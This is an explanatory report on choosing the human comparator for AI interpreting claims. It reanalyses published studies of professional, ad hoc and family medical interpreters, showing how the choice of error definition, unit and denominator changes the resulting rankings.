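# Choosing the human baseline against which AI errors are judged

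## What a comparison between AI and human error has to specify

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, used as a standard for judging an AI system. Companies and regulators use such baselines to decide whether a system is ready for use, for instance when a company says that its driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The group of people is called the comparator. People differ a lot in skill at most tasks, so the same system can beat one comparator and lose to another.

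*Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) reports on 32 visits by Spanish-speaking patients to a public hospital clinic in Northern California, recorded in 2005. In one visit, the doctor said the patient could take two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter told the patient in Spanish to take them every four hours. A patient who followed the interpreter's version around the clock would take 6 grams of acetaminophen a day, when the doctor had meant at most 4.

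If a vendor claims that its AI interpreter "makes fewer errors than a human", it needs to specify which human it means. A doctor's words could reach a Spanish-speaking patient through a trained interpreter, in the room or on video, or through a nurse who happens to speak Spanish or the patient's daughter. The doctor can now also use a translation app on a phone, or doctor and patient may get by without an interpreter on the few words they share.

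### Who interprets

Interpreting means turning live speech or signing in one language into live speech or signing in another. Translation works on recorded material, usually text. *Language, Interpretation, and Translation*, a National Academy of Medicine paper on language in health care, identifies time as the real difference, because a translator can look things up and revise, while an interpreter has to produce a version immediately.

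Professional interpreters are people paid to interpret, and their training varies widely. Nápoles and colleagues recorded professionals who had completed a 40-hour course and passed an oral and written examination in both languages. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared a phone app with bilingual people who had finished one of two four-week courses, none of whom held certification from the national board. Other professionals have master's degrees. A study that reports only that it used "professional interpreters" therefore leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about them.

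US regulations use a stricter term, "qualified interpreter". *§ 92.4 Definitions*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as someone who has shown proficiency in both languages, follows the profession's ethics, and can interpret accurately "without changes, omissions, or additions". Read literally, that describes an interpreter who makes no errors, and no group of professionals that researchers have recorded comes close to it.

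An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who interprets because they are present, such as a nurse, a clerk or a relative. If they are related to the patient, they are also called a family interpreter. The five ad hoc interpreters in the California recordings were four adult children and a nurse. Some bilingual nurses fall outside this group because the same regulations recognise "qualified bilingual/multilingual staff", who have demonstrated their command of both languages, including medical vocabulary, and who talk to patients directly as part of their job.

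Speaking two languages is not enough to interpret well. *Language, Interpretation, and Translation* retells the case of an 18-year-old of Cuban descent who arrived with an abnormal mental state, complaining of being "intoxicado". An untrained interpreter took this to mean intoxicated, but in the patient's dialect it meant nauseated. Clinicians treated him for a drug overdose. He became paraplegic from a ruptured brain aneurysm, and the malpractice suit ended in a $71 million award. The paper also describes a 12-year-old who had to interpret at his own emergency visit. His mother said he had been dizzy and pale, but he told the doctor she had said he was "like" paralyzed.

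US law already ranks these people as interpreters for clinics that take federal health funding. eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a clinic to offer a qualified interpreter. A child may interpret only during an emergency, while the clinic finds a qualified interpreter who then checks what the child conveyed. Outside an emergency, an accompanying adult may interpret if the patient requests this in private, with a qualified interpreter present, and the adult agrees. A qualified human translator must review machine translation wherever accuracy is essential, which is workable for a discharge letter but hard to picture during a conversation.

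### Kinds of error

Researchers who study recorded visits usually sort interpreting errors into five categories. The examples below come from the transcripts of Nápoles and colleagues.

| Category | What the interpreter does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out something the speaker said | A clinician says there is no infection and all else looks good, then asks about surgery on the face. The interpreter passes on only the part about surgery. |
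| Addition | Puts in something the speaker did not say | A patient says he does not hear well and his ears feel more blocked on some days. The interpreter adds that he is deaf. |
| Substitution | Replaces a word or phrase and so changes the meaning | The patient says that she got a medicine. The interpreter says that her medicine changed. |
| Editorializing | Inserts a personal opinion | A patient says she has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter remarks that this makes no sense for diabetes. |
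| False fluency | Uses an incorrect word or phrase | A blood pressure of 100 over 60 comes out as 100 over 610. |

The categories overlap. The Tylenol slip would fit under substitution and arguably under false fluency too. Nápoles and colleagues also needed a further category for interpreters who answer for the patient or the clinician. In their example, the clinician asks how often the patient's chest pain comes, and the interpreter replies, without asking her, that she has had it for a week. A daughter who lives with the patient is much better placed to answer for her than a stranger interpreting by video.

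None of these labels measures harm. Leaving out "um" and leaving out an allergy are both omissions. So researchers usually also have clinicians review each error, and count it as consequential if the clinicians judge that it could affect diagnosis, treatment or the patient's understanding. The clinician who judged the app's output for Feinberg and colleagues accepted "fissure" in place of "laceration", since both are breaks in the skin, but marked "cyst" in place of "sciatica" as clinically wrong.

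### The form of a complete claim

A claim that an AI makes fewer errors than people is complete when it fills every slot in this sentence:

> System S makes fewer errors of kind K, per unit U, than people H, on task T, under conditions C.

Consider an invented claim: "The app makes fewer consequential errors per visit than the clinic's untrained bilingual nurse, when interpreting routine diabetes check-ups in Spanish in a quiet room." Suppose it rests on the figures below, and that people say less when every sentence has to go through a phone.

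| Interpreter | Utterances per visit | Consequential errors per visit | Consequential errors per 100 utterances |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | 80 | 4 | 5.0 |
| Untrained nurse | 150 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Trained interpreter | 150 | 2 | 1.3 |

An utterance is one stretch of speech that the interpreter is given to render. The claim is true as worded, because 4 is less than 6. With the same app, it becomes false if only H changes, from the nurse to the trained interpreter. It also becomes false if H remains the nurse and only U changes, from visits to utterances, because the app then has 5 errors per hundred and the nurse has 4.

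The comparison by Feinberg and colleagues shows how a real study fills the slots. S was Google Translate's voice mode as it stood in early 2026, and H was the interpreters from the four-week courses. K was a clinically wrong rendering. U was a segment of a doctor's speech, 78.5 words long on average. Each side produced 84 renderings, from 14 segments in six languages, and the clinician marked about 28 of the app's and 4 of the interpreters' as clinically wrong. T covered only speech from doctor to patient, which is narrower than the title might suggest. C differed a little between the two sides, because the interpreters worked from the original recordings while the app worked from an investigator reading the sentences aloud. That difference probably does not explain a gap of this size, but readers can consider it only because Feinberg and colleagues reported it.

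Test conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 960 questions about images to 153 people and 20 AI models. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only 6 models beat them. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduce such tests. Roughly half gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. Similarly, an interpreter who may ask the doctor to repeat a sentence works under different conditions from one who hears a recording once.

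The unit and the task are harder to specify outside the laboratory. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine the case of self-driving cars. Crash reports to the US road safety regulator are counts, so a fleet that drives more miles can report more crashes even if it drives better. Dividing by miles still doesn't make the comparison fair if one fleet keeps to easy roads.

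Some medical visits are easier to interpret than others. If clinic staff book a professional interpreter for a cancer diagnosis and let a patient's son interpret at a blood pressure check, the professional's errors come from a harder conversation. Nápoles and colleagues could not assign interpreters to visits at random, because clinic staff thought it unethical to assign anyone an untrained one. They adjusted for the complexity and length of each visit instead, which helps, but only five visits used ad hoc interpreters, so the adjustment had little data behind it.

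Lin and colleagues add that somebody has to detect the errors, and may detect more of them on one side than the other. An app can log everything that passes through it, but there is no record of what a daughter tells her mother in an examination room unless a researcher records it. A claim's conditions should therefore include how the errors on each side were found.

A reporting standard from another field gives a usable minimum for what to report about H. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers who report tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. Developers should also report any important difference between the test given to people and the one given to the model.

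### Consequential share and consequential rate

Once judges have marked the consequential errors, there are two common ways to turn them into a percentage. The consequential share is consequential errors divided by all errors. The consequential rate is consequential errors divided by the amount of work done, such as utterances, words or visits. The two can rank the same interpreters in opposite orders. In this invented example each interpreter handles 200 utterances:

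| | All errors | Consequential errors | Consequential share | Consequential rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter A | 20 | 4 | 20% | 2 per 100 utterances |
| Interpreter B | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5 per 100 utterances |

B looks better by share and is much worse by rate. A patient would want A, who makes fewer than half as many dangerous mistakes over the same amount of talk. The arithmetic connecting the two measures is short:

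consequential rate = (all errors ÷ utterances) × consequential share

Interpreter A's rate of harmful errors is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and B's is 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05. The share of errors that are harmful ignores the first factor, which is how often the interpreter makes an error. The share can also rise when an interpreter improves. If A stopped making her 16 harmless errors, her share would jump from 20% to 100%, though no patient would be worse off.

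Published figures include both shares and rates. Nápoles and colleagues report that 7.1% of errors were moderately or highly significant, which is a share of all errors. The 4.8% that Feinberg and colleagues give for their interpreters is a rate per segment of speech, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Three standards

Choosing H also involves a decision about how good the AI has to be. Three standards are in play.

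Under the superhuman standard, the AI must be clearly better than competent or expert people before anyone uses it. For interpreting, H would be well-trained professionals.

Under the median-human standard, the AI must do at least as well as the middle-ranked person among those who do the task. If a hospital's 101 interpreters are ranked by their rate of consequential errors, the AI has to match the fifty-first.

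Under the best-available-alternative standard, the AI must do better than whoever or whatever would actually be used without it. That could be a professional available by video within two minutes at one clinic, and the patient's son or nobody at another.

### Why interpreting suits the question

In many fields these standards are hard to tell apart, because only trained people do the work or nobody has measured untrained people. Interpreters range from graduates of interpreting programmes to children, and researchers have recorded most of these groups at work. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a literature review, describes a 2012 study in which Flores counted errors in 57 visits to a children's emergency department in Massachusetts, 20 with a professional interpreter, 27 with an ad hoc interpreter and 10 with none. For *The Effect of Language Barrier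 and Non-professional Interpreters*, researchers recorded 20 emergency interviews in which relatives interpreted between Azeri-speaking patients and Persian-speaking staff. These samples are small, and much of the American evidence concerns Spanish, so the results apply less well to, for example, a Burmese speaker in a rural clinic.

The alternatives are also still in use. According to the 2026 review *Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*, before certification standards arrived in the mid-1990s, professional interpreters took part in only 15% of medical encounters with patients who spoke little English. Ad hoc interpreters covered 39%, and the remaining 46% had no language help. In some regions, ad hoc interpreters still handled up to half of interpreted encounters in the early 2010s, but their use has fallen since. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication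 between Hmong patients and clinicians* (2025) describes a similar mix of mostly trained professionals, sometimes bilingual health workers, and in some cases family members or volunteers.

Some clinics now also use AI to translate for patients. Feinberg and colleagues chose Google Translate because it is the tool that free and volunteer clinics for refugees and immigrants mostly use. Larger institutions are trying AI translation too. Lagonsin (June 2026) reported in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* that an Australian health network was testing a real-time AI translation tool across its hospitals and clinics, beginning with ten languages. Of the network's patients, 45% speak a language other than English at home.

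## Deciding what counts as an error and what to divide it by

Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003) compared interpreters in a much-quoted study, *Errors in medical interpretation and their potential clinical consequences in pediatric encounters*. Over seven months, they taped and transcribed 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's outpatient clinic. Hospital interpreters worked at six visits. At the other seven, the ad hoc interpreters were nurses, social workers and, in one case, the patient's 11-year-old sister. The researchers counted 396 errors and judged which of them could have had clinical consequences. In one, an interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, into her child's ears.

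In one study, 53% of hospital interpreters' errors were judged consequential, against 77% of ad hoc interpreters' errors. These percentages are shares of the errors each group made, so they don't show how often either group made a consequential error. Later researchers have nonetheless read them as showing that the hospital interpreters were less prone to dangerous mistakes.

### Recalculating the 2003 figures

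The counts in the paper's own tables are enough to work out the rates.

| | Hospital interpreters | Ad hoc interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 6 | 7 |
| All errors | 231 | 165 |
| Consequential errors | 123 | 127 |
| Consequential share | 53% | 77% |
| All errors per visit | 38.5 | 23.6 |
| Consequential errors per visit | 20.5 | 18.1 |
| All errors per 1,000 words | about 9.8 | about 6.5 |
| Consequential errors per 1,000 words | about 5.2 | about 5.0 |

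The published ranking disappears because the two groups made nearly the same number of consequential errors over nearly the same amount of talk. A smaller share of the hospital interpreters' errors was consequential because they also made 108 errors that the judges thought harmless, while the ad hoc interpreters made only 38.

The 11-year-old had a large effect on these numbers. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, repeats the finding that 84% of her 58 errors had potential consequences. Those 49 errors, all from one of the seven ad hoc visits, make up 39% of the group's consequential errors. The other six visits had 107 errors, of which 78 were consequential. Excluding her visit lowers the consequential share of errors only slightly, from 77% to 73%, but it lowers the mean number of consequential errors per visit from 18.1 to 13.0, well below the hospital interpreters'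 20.5.

Whether to include the child interpreter depends on what the baseline is for. If children do interpret at a clinic, their errors belong in its baseline. If the clinic wants to know whether an app would do better than its bilingual nurses, one visit interpreted by a child shouldn't make up two fifths of the evidence.

Thirteen visits are far too few to show that ad hoc interpreters are better, and counting 396 errors doesn't make the sample any bigger, because errors from the same visit share an interpreter, a doctor and a topic. The hospital interpreters had little or no training, so the study compares two mostly untrained groups, one of them paid. The totals also include the clinicians' own mistakes. If a doctor gets a word wrong while speaking Spanish herself, that isn't evidence about her interpreter.

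Later citations can easily omit the interpreters' lack of training. *Alterations in Medical Interpretation During Routine Primary Care* (Jackson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2011) cites the 53% and 77% as rates for "trained vs. untrained" interpreters. Anyone who took the 53% from that paper as a baseline for trained professionals would be using a figure for interpreters who lacked training.

### How much speech goes into one unit

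Laws, Heckscher and colleagues (2004), in *A new method for evaluating the quality of medical interpretation*, also scored 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's clinics at a teaching hospital. These are probably the same recordings, since both papers have the same number of visits, the same kind of clinic and two researchers in common. This time they cut the transcripts into segments, each a continuous stretch of talk in one language plus any translation of it. Of the segments that needed translating, 66.1% contained substantial errors or omissions or were never translated.

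If the recordings are the same, one could say that the interpreting in those 13 visits had a consequential error in about 0.5% of words or a substantial failure in about 66% of segments. A vendor who wants human interpreters to look bad would quote the second figure. The two figures count different kinds of error, but most of the gap comes from the denominator, since a segment holds many words and one bad mistake is enough to make it fail.

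The 66.1% also includes speech that nobody interpreted. Jackson and colleagues counted only utterances given to the interpreter, so their figures would leave out a remark that the doctor made to a nurse and the mother never heard in Spanish. This difference matters when comparing interpreters with an app, because if staff don't switch the app on for small talk or a quick question at the door, the app makes no errors in that speech, but the patient still misses it.

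Longer stretches of speech are harder to interpret. Laws and colleagues found that quality fell as the number of words in a segment rose. *Alterations in Spanish Language Interpretation During Pediatric Critical Care Family Meetings* (Sinow, Corso and colleagues, 2017) found changes in 56% of utterances at nine meetings, with more changes in longer utterances, and advises doctors to pause before they reach 20 words. *Medical Team Practices and Interpreter Alterations on Family-Centered Rounds* (Parente, Robles and colleagues, 2024) studied ward rounds that a child's family joins. It found that interpreters lost more information, and more expressions of support and partnership, when the medical team spoke more sentences before pausing.

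Even if length made interpreting no harder, long utterances would look worse. Suppose an interpreter gets one sentence in ten wrong, whatever the doctor does. If the doctor pauses after every sentence, 10% of utterances contain an error. If the doctor pauses after every four, and errors fall independently, the figure is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

or 34%, from the same interpreter making the same mistakes. Phone apps tend to push people towards short, separate sentences. An app could therefore get a lower error rate per utterance than an equally accurate interpreter who has to take in four sentences at once.

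Dividing by the number of words avoids most of this, as long as the words counted are the original speaker's. If the denominator is the interpreter's own word count, padding every answer lowers the error rate, and leaving things out shrinks the denominator.

### A deliberate best case

Jackson and colleagues wanted to know how accurate interpreting is under ideal conditions. They recorded 38 visits to a primary care clinic for immigrants and refugees in the Pacific Northwest, in Cantonese, Mandarin, Somali, Spanish and Vietnamese. The 16 interpreters were hospital employees with at least five years' service. They had passed the state's spoken and written tests and completed a 40-hour course, and they received weekly supervision. The doctors and patients already knew each other. The researchers left out visits that involved cancer, psychiatric illness, domestic violence, the end of life or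 new symptoms.

Jackson and colleagues counted alterations, meaning any medically meaningful change, harmful or beneficial, between what a speaker said and what the interpreter passed on. An average visit lasted about 15 minutes and had 112.7 utterances and 34.7 alterations, or 31 alterations per 100 utterances. They reported this as 31% of utterances containing an alteration, but the true proportion must be somewhat lower, because one utterance can contain several. For example, when one patient said that he had something "gooey" in his eye and that it itched, the interpreter left out the discharge, added that the eyes were blurry, and turned part of the complaint into distress, which made three alterations in a single utterance.

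The paper's other headline number, 5%, is easier to get badly wrong. The abstract gives it as the proportion of *alterations* that were clinically significant, but the tables give it as a rate per *utterance*. The abstract's wording implies 1.7 significant alterations in an average visit, while the tables' wording implies between five and six. The larger number is the one to use because the tables show the calculation.

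Jackson and colleagues then compared their 5% with the 53% from the 2003 study and found it smaller "by an order of magnitude". But their 5% is a share of utterances, and the 53% is a share of errors. The matching figure for their own interpreters is 5 ÷ 31, or about 16%, so the trained interpreters still did better, but by a factor of about three rather than ten. Jackson and colleagues also compared their 16% for omissions with 51% in the earlier study, but that 16% is again per utterance. Omissions made up about half of all alterations in both studies.

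The rate also varied by language. Interpreters made 22 alterations per 100 utterances in Spanish, 35 in Vietnamese and 56 in Mandarin. All three Mandarin visits had the same interpreter, so the Mandarin rate may reflect one person's habits. If a hospital used the overall rate of 31 as its human baseline for Spanish, an AI could make more alterations than the interpreters did in Spanish and still meet the baseline.

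### Family conferences in intensive care

Pham and colleagues published a much worse result in 2008, also with professional interpreters. They recorded ten conferences in which intensive-care staff and relatives discussed a gravely ill patient's prognosis and what to do next. Kleinpell (2008) reports in *How Effective is Communication in the ICU* that the interpreters altered 261 of the clinicians' 480 passages of speech and 61 of the families' 103, or 322 of 583 (55%) overall. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at one of the same hospitals, cite 78% as the share of those alterations that were potentially significant.

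| | Flores and colleagues, hospital interpreters | Jackson and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Children's outpatient clinic | Routine primary care | Intensive-care family conferences |
| Visits or meetings | 6 | 38 | 10 |
| Interpreters | Little or no training | Tested, 40-hour course, five years' service | State-certified |
| Alterations per 100 utterances or passages | Not comparable | 31 | 55 |
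| Consequential share | 53% | about 16% | 78% |
| Consequential alterations per visit | 20.5 | about 6 | about 25 |

Multiplying 55% by 78% gives roughly 43 consequential alterations per 100 passages, against 5 per 100 utterances in primary care. A good part of this gap comes from differences in the unit and the definition of error. The setting may also contribute, since Jackson and colleagues describe the conferences as arguably a worst case, with complex illness, strong emotions, doctors who didn't know the patient, and interpreters from an agency.

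An error rate depends on the unit used to count errors. *Families with limited English proficiency receive less information and support* (Thornton, Pham and colleagues, 2008) describes ten interpreted conferences, probably the same ten, that lasted 26.3 minutes on average. With 58 passages per conference, there was one passage about every 27 seconds. The primary care visits had one utterance every six to nine seconds. A passage in intensive care therefore took up three or four times as much meeting time as an utterance in the clinic, which gave the interpreter more chances to change something. Regrouping the clinic's utterances into stretches that long would turn 5 consequential alterations per 100 into 15 to 20.

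The definitions also differ. Pallimed's *Alterations of content of family meetings by medical interpreters* (2008) explains that Pham and colleagues counted an alteration as significant if it could affect the goals of the conference. Those goals included building rapport and learning what the family valued, as well as conveying the medical facts, so leaving out a doctor's "I'm so sorry" counts as significant. Jackson and colleagues considered only effects on clinical outcomes, for example through the medical history, diagnosis or treatment plan, and would probably not have counted that omission.

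Some of the interpreters' alterations in intensive care would count as errors under any definition. One doctor called a cancer "very rapidly progressing", and the interpreter told the family that it starts gradually. According to Pallimed, an average conference contained 16 alterations that could affect treatment decisions, or about 27 per 100 passages, compared with 43 per 100 under the broader definition.

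| Basis of the count | Consequential alterations per 100 units |
|---|---|
| Primary care, as published | 5 |
| Primary care, in stretches as long as an intensive-care passage | 15 to 20 |
| Intensive care, only those that could affect treatment decisions | about 27 |
| Intensive care, as published | about 43 |

This rough estimate leaves a difference between 15 to 20 and 27 to be explained by the setting, the interpreters and the judges, instead of one between 5 and 43. The true difference may be larger, because staff and relatives probably spent part of each conference talking without the interpreter. If so, the passages were shorter than 27 seconds and the regrouped figure for primary care is too high. The effect of the setting also can't be separated from that of the people, because one study used the hospital's own staff and the other used an agency.

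Even error categories with the same name can differ between studies. Jackson and colleagues used "editorializing" to mean that an interpreter offered an opinion, while Pham and colleagues used it to mean that an interpreter combined at least two of omission, addition and substitution in one passage. Editorializing was the rarest category in primary care and one of the two most common in intensive care, but because the definitions differ, this doesn't show that interpreters in intensive care offer more opinions.

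### Alterations that help

Some changes interpreters make help the patient. In the primary care study, one doctor recommended cataract surgery on a patient's second eye. The interpreter passed this on word for word, then told the doctor in English that the problem was funding. She had been with the patient at an earlier appointment, where staff had suggested seeing a social worker about insurance. Other interpreters told patients where to find the laboratory or how to get a refill faster. Jackson and colleagues coded these changes as clinically significant and positive. They found 5 clinically significant changes per 100 utterances, of which 1 was helpful and 4 were harmful.

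Counting helpful alterations as errors can make one group of interpreters look worse than another even when their rates of harmful alterations are the same. Somali interpreters had the highest rate of significant alterations, at 7 per 100 utterances, compared with 5 for Cantonese and Vietnamese interpreters. But 3 of the 7 were helpful, and the rate of harmful alterations was 4 per 100 in all three languages.

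How many helpful alterations researchers find depends on the setting and on what they think an interpreter is for. Kleinpell reports that 7% of the significant alterations in intensive care were helpful. Parente and colleagues recorded ward rounds and found a potentially negative alteration in 155 of 529 segments and a positive one in 45. Pham and colleagues suggest that doctors and interpreters should agree before a meeting whether the interpreter will translate strictly or act as a "cultural broker", who also explains each side to the other. A broker would add things on purpose, and a judge who expected strict translation would mark those additions as errors.

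US regulations take the strict view and allow a qualified interpreter no additions. This is defensible because an interpreter who volunteers information is sometimes wrong, and neither the doctor nor the patient can easily tell which words are the interpreter's own. But the cataract patient would have been worse off with a perfectly literal interpreter, unless someone else had mentioned the money. An AI interpreter built only to translate would make no additions, harmful or helpful, and a baseline that counts only errors would reflect only the absence of harmful ones.

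It makes sense to report harmful and helpful alterations separately and not subtract one from the other, because a tip about the laboratory doesn't make up for a wrong dose.

### Whether judges agree

All these numbers depend on people reading transcripts and deciding which errors could have had consequences, whether or not they did. At 4 potentially harmful alterations per 100 utterances, an average primary care visit contained four or five, and the clinic was chosen because everything there was routine. Most of those patients presumably came to no harm.

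In the 2003 study, more than one judge coded two of the 13 transcripts, and the team refined its definitions after comparing the results. One author then coded the other 11, so the error counts for most visits reflect one person's reading. If that person was strict about omissions, every interpreter who tended to summarise would look worse, and the totals wouldn't show this.

Jackson and colleagues had at least one physician and one research associate code each transcript separately. Two physicians decided which alterations were clinically significant. As a check, both judged the same two visits, and they agreed completely. That's reassuring, but at five or six significant alterations per visit, the check covered only about 11 of them.

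A percentage of agreement can also flatter the judges when consequential errors are rare. Suppose two judges each mark 5% of utterances as consequential, completely at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances, nearly always because neither marked anything. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

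Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Reporting only that the judges agreed 95% of the time doesn't show how far they exceeded chance. If the two judges agree on 95% of utterances, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.47, which is mediocre. If they are sorting errors instead and each marks 63% as consequential (the overall share in the 2003 study), chance agreement is only about 53%, and the same 95% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.89.

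The judges also rely on another interpreter. For both the primary care and the intensive-care recordings, the researchers had interpreters who were not at the meetings translate the speech into English, then compared the original interpreter's version with that translation. If the later translator misheard a word, the judges may have wrongly blamed the original interpreter. Pham and colleagues checked the accuracy of the translators they hired, and this check is just as necessary when the interpreter on the recording is an AI.

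### What to write down

Whoever sets a human baseline should settle the following before anyone scores a transcript, and apply the same rules to the AI:

- What counts as an error. The rules need to cover the awkward cases, such as a dropped "um", a summary that keeps the meaning, an interpreter who answers for the patient, and speech that nobody interpreted. Clinicians' own slips should go in a separate column.
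- What makes an error consequential. "Could change the treatment" and "could damage rapport" are both reasonable tests, but they give different numbers, so it is best to mark each error on both.
- How to record alterations that help, and whether the interpreter's instructions allowed them.
- Where one utterance ends and the next begins, with the average length on each side of the comparison. If the app's utterances average 10 words and the interpreter's average 40, a rate per utterance is close to useless.
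- The main denominator. The original speaker's words are the safest choice for comparing accuracy. Errors per visit are worth reporting as well, because they are closer to what a patient actually goes through.
- How to average. Jackson and colleagues worked out a rate for each visit and took the mean, which gives 28 alterations per 100 utterances for Cantonese. Pooling all the Cantonese visits gives 26. The gap can be much wider when a few visits are very long.
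- Who the judges are, how many of them score each transcript, how they settle disagreements, and their kappa on a sample large enough to include plenty of consequential errors. Where possible, they should not know which renderings came from the AI.

The published baseline should then include the raw counts for every visit: errors, consequential errors, helpful alterations, utterances, words and minutes. Readers can use these counts to calculate rates with a different denominator, or to exclude the 11-year-old if they doubt she belongs in the comparison.

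## Error rates of professional, ad hoc and family interpreters

Flores repeated his comparison in 2012 with more visits and better-trained interpreters. Over 30 months, his team taped 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Of these visits, 20 had a professional interpreter, 27 had an ad hoc interpreter and 10 had none. In his summary for Physician's Weekly, Flores describes professionals as people hired specifically to provide language services, and counts even strangers from the waiting room as ad hoc interpreters.

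The team found 1,884 errors and judged that 18% of them could have had clinical consequences. In one of these, an interpreter confused tablespoons of a medicine with teaspoons. Potentially consequential errors made up 12% of errors with professional interpreters, 22% with ad hoc interpreters and 20% in visits with no interpreter.

### How the press read the shares

These percentages are shares of each group's own errors, but some journalists misread them. *Study: To minimize errors, rely on interpreters when caring for LEP patients* (2012), a trade article for hospital managers, reported them as shares of all the errors in the study. It attributed 2% of errors to professionals with at least 100 hours of training, 12% to less-trained professionals and 22% to ad hoc interpreters. This can't be right, because even with the 20% for visits without an interpreter, the shares add up to only 56%.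 American Medical Network's *Interpreters in ER may limit medical errors* (2012) correctly reported that 2% of the best-trained interpreters' own errors could have harmed the child.

Michigan Public (2012) made a subtler mistake when it reported that trained interpreters made about half as many potentially significant errors as ad hoc interpreters. KFF Health News' *Trained Interpreters For Patients With Limited English Can Help Avoid Medical Mishaps* likewise reports that ad hoc interpreters made nearly twice as many. Both claims seem to come from comparing the share of each group's errors that were potentially significant, 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 12% for trained ones. That comparison supports the claims only if the two groups made the same number of errors overall.

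If 12% of errors were consequential in visits with professionals, about 21.5% in all other visits and 18% overall, professionals must have made a little over a third of the 1,884 errors, or roughly 690. That gives about 35 errors per professional visit, 4 of them consequential, and about 32 per other visit, 7 of them consequential. The journalists' version is therefore probably close to the truth per visit, though they couldn't have known this from the percentages. Because the published percentages are rounded, the other visits could have had anywhere from nearly the same number of consequential errors per visit to almost three times as many.

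### A hundred hours of training

Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, compared with 33 for those with less training. Of the better-trained group's errors, 2% were consequential, compared with 12% of the other group's. Multiplying each median by its percentage gives about 0.2 consequential errors per visit for the better-trained interpreters and about 4 for the others. Years of experience made no measurable difference. Flores said in the trade article that an untrained interpreter with 30 years on the job was probably "making the same mistakes over and over again".

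Flores's summary doesn't give the number of visits behind the 2%, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. The well-trained interpreters made at most about a tenth of the professionals' errors, or around 70, because a much larger share at 2% would have pulled the average for all professionals below 12%. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* gives the difference between 2% and 12% a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. A standard test gives that value when the smaller group has about 50 errors. At 12 errors a visit, that would be about four visits, and 2% of 50 would be one error.

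This reconstruction assumes that the team knew every professional interpreter's training hours and used an ordinary test of proportions. If the reconstruction is roughly right, one more consequential error would have raised the 2% to 4%. The test also treats errors from the same visit as independent, which they aren't. If the well-trained interpreters worked on shorter visits, they would also have had fewer chances to make mistakes.

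It is still plausible that training helps, and a hospital has good reasons to pay for it. But a 2% baseline for professionals would be based on about four visits, possibly all with the same interpreter. Many working professionals also wouldn't belong in the group that produced that figure. The interpreters in both primary care studies had taken 40-hour courses, and Michigan Public describes a training centre in Northern Virginia that also requires at least 40 hours.

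### Rates in primary care

Nápoles and colleagues published enough detail to calculate a rate of consequential errors for each kind of interpreter. Their study covered 32 visits with 14 clinicians, and the same professional staff interpreted in person and by video. Coders marked each utterance as accurate or inaccurate. If an utterance contained several errors, they recorded only the worst, so the error rates are percentages of utterances.

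| | Professional, in person | Professional, by video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Utterances | 518 | 1,836 | 590 |
| Utterances with an error | 129 (25%) | 421 (23%) | 321 (54%) |
| Consequential errors | 4 | 31 | 27 |
| Consequential share | 3% | 7% | 8% |
| Consequential errors per 100 utterances | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Consequential errors per visit | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

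"Consequential" here means that two internists rated the error moderately or highly significant. The paper does not make clear what the 3%, 7% and 8% are percentages of. They must be shares of errors, because percentages of utterances would give about 190 consequential errors, while the paper's overall figure of 7.1% of 871 errors gives only 62. Only the counts 4, 31 and 27 fit both the rounded shares and that total. Multiplying the rounded percentages instead gives slightly lower rates of 0.75, 1.6 and 4.3 per 100 utterances.

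Consequential errors made up 8% of the ad hoc interpreters' errors and 7% of those made by professionals on video. But the ad hoc interpreters made consequential errors at nearly three times the rate of professionals on video and about six times the rate of professionals in the room. A clinic that compared only the percentages would conclude that it hardly matters whether a trained interpreter or a patient's relative interprets.

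The samples are small, however. The in-person rate comes from four errors in five visits. Nápoles and colleagues also didn't record which interpreter worked at which visit, so one very good or very bad interpreter could have had a large effect. The same staff had twice the error rate by video as in person, but the screen, harder visits or chance could explain the difference.

### An odds ratio below zero

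The paper also reports adjusted comparisons between the groups as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of utterances with an error divided by the number without, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means no difference. An odds ratio can't be negative, but the paper gives −1.25 for in-person professionals compared with ad hoc interpreters.

The printed figures are almost certainly natural logarithms of odds ratios, as statistical software usually reports them. The raw counts support this, since the odds of an error were 129 ÷ 389 in person and 321 ÷ 269 for ad hoc interpreters. The ratio of these odds is 0.28, and its logarithm is −1.28, very close to the printed figure.

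| Comparison with ad hoc interpreters | Printed figure (95% interval) | As an odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, in person | −1.25 (−1.56 to −0.95) | 0.29 (0.21 to 0.39) |
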